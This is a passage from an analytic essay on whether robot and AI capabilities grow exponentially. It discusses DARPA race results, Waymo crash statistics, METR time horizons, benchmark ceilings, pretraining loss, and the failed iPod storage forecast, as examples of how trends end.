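Four of the five finishers met the time limit. The fifth, a large truck, stopped overnight and needed about 13 hours of driving.

The median distance rose about 35-fold in 19 months. Differences in the layout of the two courses probably account for some of this. In 2004 the vehicles reached a mountainous section within the first 12 kilometres, while in 2005 the course began on a dry lake bed and the hardest mountain pass came at the end. But five vehicles got over that pass too, so the vehicles had improved.

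Faster computers can't explain much of the improvement between the two races, because computing power that doubles every two years grows only 1.7-fold in 19 months. In 2004, DARPA noted that earlier researchers had built very slow vehicles, expecting Moore's law to speed them up later. After the second race, DARPA described the competition as largely "a software race", because every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing.

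Stanley's obstacle detection shows how much software could improve results with the same hardware. Five laser scanners on the roof measured the height of the ground ahead, and the program marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed by more than 15 centimetres. But a half-degree error in the car's estimate of its tilt makes a point 25 metres away appear about 22 centimetres too high or too low. In tests, the program marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles, which could have forced the car off the road.

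An inertial system accurate enough to prevent this would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Thrun and colleagues noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser readings, so they programmed the car to require stronger evidence of an obstacle when the readings were further apart in time. They tuned the program using data from a person driving over clear ground, with everything in the car's path counted as drivable. False obstacles fell from 12.6% to 0.002% of drivable ground, a 6,300-fold improvement.

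The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for driving at 40 kilometres an hour, but the team expected to need 56. So they had the program learn the colour of the ground that the lasers had found to be safe, then look for that colour in camera images up to 70 metres ahead. If the program could not detect a clear road for 40 metres, the car slowed down.

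The vehicle with the most advanced lidar in the race, a prototype of Velodyne's 64-laser design, stopped after 42 kilometres, while Stanley won with five single-line scanners. One vehicle can fail for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the sensor, but it shows that a better part can matter little when something else goes wrong.

### How long can a car drive without help?

A better measure for a car that already drives at normal speeds is how long it can go without a failure. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI-testing research group METR, estimates this for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. It uses data from Tesla owners on how far they drove before the system switched off or they took over.

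If such interruptions occur at a constant average rate, the chance of driving for a time $t$ without one is

$$P = \exp(-t/M)$$

where $M$ is the average time between interruptions. The chance is 50% when $t = M\ln 2$, or about 0.69$M$. METR calls this the 50% time horizon, and found that it doubled about every 20 months. That is growth of about 50% a year, close to the rate for computing per dollar, though much slower than the doubling every two to six months that METR found for software and reasoning tasks.

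The data have two weaknesses. Tesla owners may use the system mainly on roads where they expect it to work, and the data exclude Waymo, a driverless taxi company that METR thinks is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo doesn't publish the figures METR would need to include it.

A 50% chance of success is also far too low for a driverless car. By the formula above, a car with a 50% chance of driving for an hour without an interruption has a 99% chance of driving for only 52 seconds. To have a 99% chance of driving for the full hour, it would need interruptions to be 69 times rarer. Even with exponential progress, if the average time between interruptions doubled every 20 months, that would take about ten years.

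Developers fix the most common failures first, and then have to drive much farther to find the rarer ones. Moravec describes the same process in factories, where engineers corrected increasingly rare problems until robots worked faultlessly for years, but only on fixed routes. Customers wanted at least six months without trouble, and rejected robots that got lost or fell down stairs after a perfect month.

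Waymo's cars no longer need someone sitting ready to take over. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles early that year, and the company gives a total of 271.3 million through June 2026. The total doubled about every five months, but this mainly reflects the number of cars on the road and is weak evidence of how well each one drives.

Crash rates are more informative. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone.

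Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has changed little as its mileage has grown. The company reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians at 56.7 million miles and 93% fewer at 271.3 million. It reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury at both 170 million and 271.3 million miles. These figures are cumulative, so they change slowly, but a 90% reduction over the last 101 million miles would have raised the any-injury figure to about 85%.

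Better driving also can't prevent every crash. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and a stopped car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. The crash rate may therefore level off even if the software keeps improving.

Independent researchers using a broader definition of a crash found a smaller advantage over human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The researchers decided from written reports which crashes a person would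 have reported, so the 68% depends partly on their judgement.

All these results apply to particular conditions. Waymo's comparison covers city streets and excludes motorways, and its cities get little snow. The cars can also get advice from a person in unusual situations. CBT News reports several recalls and federal scrutiny of specific incidents. Waymo has shown that a robot can drive more safely than people in the places where it operates, but nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

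### Why handling objects is harder to measure

In 2008 Brooks listed the manual dexterity of a six-year-old child among the abilities that robots still lacked. By late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had reported that its robots had made espresso for 13 hours, assembled boxes in a factory, and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. The robots learned partly from their own attempts and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour.

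Another company, Figure, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory over about 1,250 hours. The robots repeated one task at a fixed workstation. Figure aimed for them to place more than 99% of the parts correctly in each shift. The robots' forearms, which contain many motors and wires in a small space, were among the components that failed most often.

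Robots do much worse when the tasks are long and varied. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested programs on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, where a robot had to move around a home and use both arms. The winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for tasks it did not finish.

Researchers can't calculate a doubling time from these results because each test used different tasks, and the two companies chose their own tasks. To find out whether dexterity grows exponentially, researchers would have to repeat the same test for years, with the same objects and the same rules about human help.

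Progress is hard partly because most robots can barely feel what they touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numbed fingertips take several times as long to pick up and light a match. Brooks argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that robots can't learn such skills from videos of people, because a video doesn't record the forces on their fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots are a partial counterexample, since they folded clothes using cameras and simple grippers, but it's much easier to see whether a shirt is folded than whether a key is about to slip.

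### The case for an explosion of robots

Some writers expect cheap parts to make robots improve very quickly. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015), Gill Pratt, who had just finished running a DARPA competition for robots, compared the field with the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified rapidly. He named eight trends that help robots, including faster computers, better wireless links and more data storage. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis made a similar case in 2016, pointing to cheap sensors and processors. The later fall in lidar prices supports the part of the argument about sensors.

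Pratt argues that if robots share what they learn over the internet, each one benefits from the experience of all the others. A thousand robots that each practise for an hour a day would collect more experience in nine days than one robot practising at the same rate would in 24 years. More capable robots would also sell better, and having more of them at work would produce still more experience. Siegel (2015), in *Gill Pratt*, quotes the forecast that growth "will likely be explosive" once it begins in earnest.

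According to Afflictor's *Is A Cambrian Explosion Coming For Robotics?*, Pratt expected robotics to speed up only after the field solved the "generalizable knowledge representation problem". Robots must be able to store what they learn in a form that works in new situations. Otherwise, a robot trained in one kitchen may learn nothing that helps a robot in another. Pratt later became head of the Toyota Research Institute, and the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* summarises his more recent view that AI has improved humanoid robots but that reasoning and a shortage of data still limit them.

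Pratt's own list also includes slower trends. Five of its eight items are exponential growth in computing, storage or communications, but Pratt describes the other three, including energy storage, only as improvements. *Robotic Revolution* (Ghaffarzadeh, 2018) reports that the energy lithium-ion batteries store per kilogram tripled between 1991 and 2011. That is about 5.6% a year. At Brooks's rate of 45% a year, computing per dollar would have grown about 1,700-fold over the same period.

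Ghaffarzadeh says that chemistry limits batteries and that their improvement is not exponential, though a threefold rise over twenty years could be a slow exponential. A robot that ran for one hour on a battery from 1991 would run for only three on a battery of the same weight from 2011. James Pikul, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, calls the energy that mobile robots can store "a core limitation" of what they can do. Electric motors have improved even more slowly, with power per kilogram doubling about every 22 years.

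### How the slowest part comes to set the pace

When a task needs several parts, fast progress in one of them helps less and less. Suppose a robot takes 100 seconds to pick up an object, spending 90 on computing and 10 on moving its arm. Its computers double in speed every two years, while its arm speeds up at the same rate as motors gain power per kilogram.

| Year | Computing | Moving the arm | Total | Speed-up over the past ten years |
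|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 s | 10 s | 100 s | |
| 10 | 2.8 s | 7.3 s | 10.1 s | 9.9 times |
| 20 | 0.09 s | 5.4 s | 5.5 s | 1.9 times |
| 30 | 0.003 s | 3.9 s | 3.9 s | 1.4 times |

The robot speeds up by about 26% a year in the first decade but only about 3% a year in the third, although neither part's improvement has slowed. If the first decade's trend had continued, the robot would be about 960 times as fast after thirty years, but it is only about 25 times as fast. The Stanford Cart was like the robot in year 0, because it spent most of its time computing. Better computers could therefore make its successors much faster until something else, such as a speed limit, held them back.

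The same thing happens with reliability. If a robot sees an object correctly 99.9% of the time, plans correctly 99.9% of the time and grasps successfully 90% of the time, it completes about 89.8% of its attempts, assuming the errors are independent. Perfect vision would raise this to only 89.9%. Halving grasp failures would raise it to 94.8%.

One part can sometimes do another's job, contrary to what the argument assumes. In his slides, Brooks predicts that robots will get cheaper over time where computing can replace mechanical precision. Stanley's software, for example, made up for a cheap inertial system. A robot with good cameras can likewise correct the position of a flimsy arm as it moves, so its builder doesn't need an expensive rigid one. But software can't replace everything. It can save energy by planning a shorter route, but the robot still needs energy to lift a box.

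### Moravec's forecasts

Moravec's forecasts, which gave specific dates, tested how far computing alone could take robots. To estimate how much computing power a robot would need, he started with the retina, which detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1 billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits, so Moravec multiplied 1 billion by 75,000 and rounded the result up to 100 trillion instructions a second.

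By the same reasoning, a robot with the abilities of a lizard would need a computer that runs 20 billion instructions a second. Moravec, writing around 2008, expected such robots by 2010. They would be as big as people, and their owners could program them for almost any simple chore, such as dusting or taking out the rubbish. High-end desktop computers were already fast enough, running 50 billion instructions a second according to the article. But nobody sold a robot like that by 2010, or for well over a decade afterwards.

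Moravec's prediction about a narrower machine was more accurate. He described a robot vacuum cleaner that would map a home, remember where to recharge and empty its own dust, unlike the Roomba of the time, which moved around at random. Companies were selling vacuum cleaners with all these features by the end of the 2010s. These machines work on flat floors and don't have to pick anything up.

Moravec forecast a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities for 2040, and he expected robots to surpass people well before 2050. Neither date has passed, but computing power has again grown faster than he expected. He thought personal computers would need 20 or 30 years to reach 100 trillion instructions a second. A single H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about ten times that many simple arithmetic operations a second, though these aren't equivalent to instructions and the chip costs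 far more than a home computer.

Moravec also said it would count against his view if computers matched a whole brain's computing power and robots still lacked some animal or human skill. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers don't. Missing the 2010 date is weaker evidence against his view, because the robots also lacked suitable software, training data and hands. But it shows that computers can be powerful enough for a capability many years before robots have it.

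## Are the abilities of AI systems growing exponentially?

AI programs that work only with text and code don't need better motors or batteries. The length of the software tasks they can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and at a faster rate since about 2024. Most other measures of AI ability can't show whether growth is exponential, because they have a ceiling or no natural unit.

### Measuring ability in human working time

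METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model usually works several times faster.

METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person a time $t$ is

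$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task of length $h$. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

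METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes, a 1,500-fold increase in six years. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months over that period.

The latest estimate comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The two measurements fit this faster pace, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings and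 at most 21 months passed between the two models. At the original rate, the horizon would have been under seven hours by November 2026.

### How reliable is the time horizon?

The long horizons are uncertain because METR has timed people on few long tasks. In January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The upper bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the best estimate, down from 4.4 times with the earlier, smaller set of tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It responded by adding much longer tasks in November.

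An error in the horizon matters less for the trend. If every reading is too high by the same factor, the line moves up on a logarithmic scale but keeps its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at the latest rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tested. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

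The slope would change if the error depended on the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

Making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the performance of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Some of the exponential growth in the time horizon may have been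 easy to achieve.

Many critics object to the 50% threshold because an employer would not keep a worker who failed half the time. METR replies that the 80% horizon shows a very similar trend, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, with results that a few broken tasks could distort. Under the formula, the threshold does not affect the doubling time as long as $\beta$ stays the same. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is always a ninety-ninth of it, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

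The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR accepts that ordinary work is messier and that models do worse on it. One of its *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard automated test. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. The rates differ too, as the 20-month doubling time for Tesla's driving system shows.

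The November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark horizon. But Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is too short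 to establish a growth rate, but the slower growth is a reason not to apply METR's doubling time to office work.

Others expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, usually because they think a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months, as Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of working hours has an even chance of finishing a 34-hour task. Halving the mistake rate to 1% raises that to 69 hours, and eliminating mistakes would make the horizon unlimited. A small final improvement in reliability could therefore make the horizon rise sharply.

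### Why test scores flatten

Most AI tests give a score between 0% and 100%, so the scores have to level off even if ability doesn't. In the table, a model's ability rises by one unit a year, and its score on each test follows a logistic curve.

| Year | Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 6 | 98% | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

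Between years 6 and 8, the score on the easier test rises by less than two points, while the score on the harder test rises by 38 points. Someone who used only the easier test would think progress had nearly stopped. In practice, scores may level off below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many tests. Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability $C$ will score

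$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(C - D))}$$

on a test of difficulty $D$, where $a$ is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores together. As old tests become too easy, harder ones keep the index rising.

But the index has no natural unit. The formula uses only the difference between $C$ and $D$, so adding 100 to every value of both would change none of the predicted scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have index scores of 127 and 149, a rise of 17%. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, their scores would be 27 and 49, a rise of 81%. A percentage growth rate for the index therefore has no meaning. It is equally correct to describe a straight-line rise in the index as exponential growth in the odds of success on any given test, just as a steady gain in Elo points means exponential growth in the odds of winning a chess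 game.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes this argument about all measures of AI ability. We would need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement to say whether ability grows exponentially, just as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that nobody has such a scale. The time horizon is measured in units of human time, so it can grow exponentially, but Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of human time aren't equal amounts of difficulty.

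An index can still show whether progress has sped up or slowed down relative to its own past. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI compared had sped up. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The faster progress may therefore be partly specific to the skills that companies trained.

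The best score can also start rising faster because a different company takes the lead. The blogger nostalgebraist points out, in a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic since that month and thought AI's help with research probably caused much of it. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, each company sped up once, which is weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

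### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is pretraining, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

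*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

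Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast made in January 2026 that assumed a constant rate would have been badly wrong. Using an exponential instead of a straight line would have made little difference, because the two are almost the same over so small a range.

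The exact factor is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The text sample was also small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures may not correct for this. The change could have hidden progress in 2024, but it can't explain a drop in 2026.

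The drop may be a one-time step rather than a lasting new rate. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average rate since 2022 is a better guide than either line. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to about 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, which fits the view that part of the break was specific to OpenAI.

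Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index shows a matching break. One reason, as Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that the loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimated the size of this effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, index scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

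METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that gets better at checking and revising its work over thousands of tokens can score higher without predicting the next token any better. This hypothesis would explain why the index kept rising while the loss hardly moved.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent in small models and appear in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models. For example, the largest version of GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a version one-thirteenth the size did so less than 10% of the time.

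Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the scoring can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

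Later work found that scoring doesn't explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss. On some tests, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice results are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers.

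All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many purposes. A mathematical proof with one false step isn't a proof, so an AI system that gradually makes fewer errors can suddenly become useful to mathematicians. OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with the model whose loss was about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters therefore can't use a smooth loss curve alone to predict when a particular ability will arrive.

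### Must the growth soon flatten?

Every exponential trend in AI depends on something that can run out. Spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent pace, and reinforcement learning brought fast gains partly because companies started with so little of it. Loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If it kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in less than five years, so the decline has to slow before then.

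Pretraining did stall at OpenAI for a time, as some people claimed. According to Mowshowitz, the company's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But the time horizon kept growing because reasoning and reinforcement learning improved. Then the loss began falling again, and in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats the new figures as evidence against a plateau. This pattern, in which some methods improve while another stalls, resembles the overlapping S-curves of earlier technologies.

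AI systems have improved faster in 2026 than one forecaster's median guess, which was that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The growth rate of 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the forecaster guessed higher because growth might already have sped up, and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the edge of the forecaster's range and roughly twice what the older rate implied.

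A single forecast can't show how accurate forecasters are in general, but a horizon above the old trend is evidence against the prediction that growth would flatten by 2026. But AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending during this period, so the record can't show how fast the horizon would grow if spending levelled off.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that small changes in the measurements greatly change the estimated ceiling when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve. A ceiling could therefore be close without being visible in the time horizons measured so far.

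## How far ahead can an exponential trend be trusted?

Forecasts from an exponential trend gradually get worse the further ahead they extend, and their errors grow faster once they cover a longer period than the past data does. They can also fail suddenly if people stop wanting more of whatever the trend measures, as happened with the iPod, Apple's portable music player.

### The 40,000-gigabyte iPod

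In the 2008 slides, Brooks observed that the storage in an iPod costing about $400 was doubling every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Brooks extended the trend with the formula

$$\text{gigabytes} = 10 \times 2^{\text{year} - 2003}$$

This gives about 40,000 gigabytes in 2015 and 40 million in 2025. By 2020 an iPod would hold 819,200 films, more than twice as many as the film database IMDb listed at the time. Brooks expected robots to benefit too, since they could carry enormous databases without a network connection.

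The growth stopped that same year. In September 2008 the iPod classic, the model with the most storage, had 120 gigabytes (Fortune, 2008). In July 2015 a $399 iPod touch had 128 gigabytes, a new maximum for that model (Apple, 2015), so the forecast was 320 times too high. Part of the $399 paid for a touchscreen and cameras, but that explains little of the gap. By 2025 there was no iPod to compare with the forecast, because *The music lives on* (Apple, 2022) had announced the end of the last model.

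The original record was also less regular than it looked. The table compares Brooks's trend with the largest iPod that $400 would buy, using prices from Apple's announcements (2002, 2003, 2005, 2006, 2007).

| Year | Brooks's trend | Largest iPod for $400 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | | 10 GB |
| 2003 | 10 GB | 20 GB |
| 2004 | 20 GB | 40 GB |
| 2005 | 40 GB | 60 GB |
| 2006 | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| 2007 | 160 GB | 160 GB |
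| 2008 | 320 GB | 120 GB |
| 2015 | 40,960 GB | 128 GB |

Between July 2002 and September 2007, capacity took about 15 months to double, not 12. At that rate, the forecast for 2015 would have fallen to about 11,000 gigabytes, still almost 90 times too high.

The forecast failed mainly because customers had enough storage. Brooks himself described 10 gigabytes on his slide as enough for most people's music. In 2003 Apple calculated that 10,000 songs would take a month to play back to back. At that rate, the 40,000 songs on the largest 2007 model would last four months, and a 40,000-gigabyte iPod would hold about 83 years of music.

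Apple could have made an iPod with more storage. The Register's *Tim Cook* (2014) reports that Toshiba had produced suitable drives of 220 and 240 gigabytes, but Apple didn't use them. When Apple dropped the iPod classic in 2014, its chief executive, Tim Cook, said that continuing it would have taken a massive engineering effort for very few customers. Toshiba's drives show that demand for more storage ran out before drives reached their physical limit, though they don't prove that anyone could have fitted 40,000 gigabytes in a pocket. Customers were moving to phones and streaming, which gave them access to millions of songs without storing them.

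Brooks (2017) used the failed forecast to warn against "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential growth will continue. According to Brooks, this assumption can fail because growth reaches a physical limit, demand runs out, or the growth was never exponential. Brooks put AI in the last group, arguing that the success of deep learning was an isolated event and that no law determined how often such advances would come. This part of the argument has held up less well, since the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially for seven years. Wladawsky-Berger quotes a later version of the warning that is easier to defend, which is that it is a mistake to assume something will follow a Moore-like law without a good reason.

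### How trends end

Some trends end at a physical limit. The speed of sound, for example, limits how often a sonar sensor can take readings. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks similarly argues that robots that lift things could perhaps become twice as efficient, so he doesn't expect their price to fall exponentially.

Other trends end because people are satisfied. The bias of airliner gyroscopes has barely changed since the 1970s, because airlines have had little need to reduce it.

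A trend can also end because people switch to another technology. Robot builders replaced rings of sonar sensors with laser scanners for most mapping. Someone who correctly predicted that robots would make better maps could still have been wrong about how many sonar sensors they would carry.

Finally, progress can become too expensive. For example, a lidar needs about a hundred times as many detectors for each direction to detect objects ten times as far away.

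Chip makers have kept Moore's law going by doing much more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They describe growth with a simple equation:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

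Chip density grew steadily by about 35% a year, doubling every two years. But research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the growth rate constant. A chart of chip density wouldn't show this increase in effort. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and for treatments of cancer and heart disease.

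If chip makers stopped adding researchers, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to about 3.3 years after a decade and 4.7 years after two decades. This assumes that research gets harder as chips improve, not simply as time passes. Chips would keep improving, but no longer exponentially.

Equipment costs have risen even faster. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that a typical chipmaking machine cost $12,000 in 1968 and expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years of the talk. That would be a thousandfold increase, with a doubling time of about three years.

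Moore also extrapolated the chip industry's sales growth. At that rate, sales would reach 10% of world output by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century, which is impossible. He concluded that growth would have to slow and that the pace of progress would depend increasingly on money. Chip sales were still below 1% of world output in 2024.

### Why the end is hard to see coming

A trend that is about to flatten can look almost exactly like one that will continue. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. By the time an exponential with nearly the same initial growth rate has reached $E$, the logistic curve has reached

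$$\frac{100E}{99 + E}$$

The table shows both curves for an exponential that doubles every two years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 11 | 10 | 10% |
| 8.9 | 22 | 18 | 21% |
| 10.9 | 44 | 31 | 43% |
| 13.3 | 99 | 50 | 98% |
| 16.9 | 352 | 78 | 351% |

In year 6.9 the gap between the exponential and the logistic curve is only 10%, and logistic growth has slowed from 41% to 37% a year. Few people would notice this slowdown in noisy real data. The yearly change in solar panel prices, for example, typically differs from its average by about 15%. But about three doublings later, the exponential is almost twice as high as the logistic curve.

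Early readings are also a poor guide to the height of the ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead of 100, the logistic curve would be at 10.9 instead of 10 in year 6.9. A measurement error of 9% could therefore hide the difference between a ceiling that will soon slow growth and one ten times as high.

The fall in iPod capacity came with even less warning. Capacity had doubled in the year before, so even a forecaster watching closely for a slowdown would have seen none.

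### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be and tested the answer on 53 technologies. They treat cost as a random walk with a trend:

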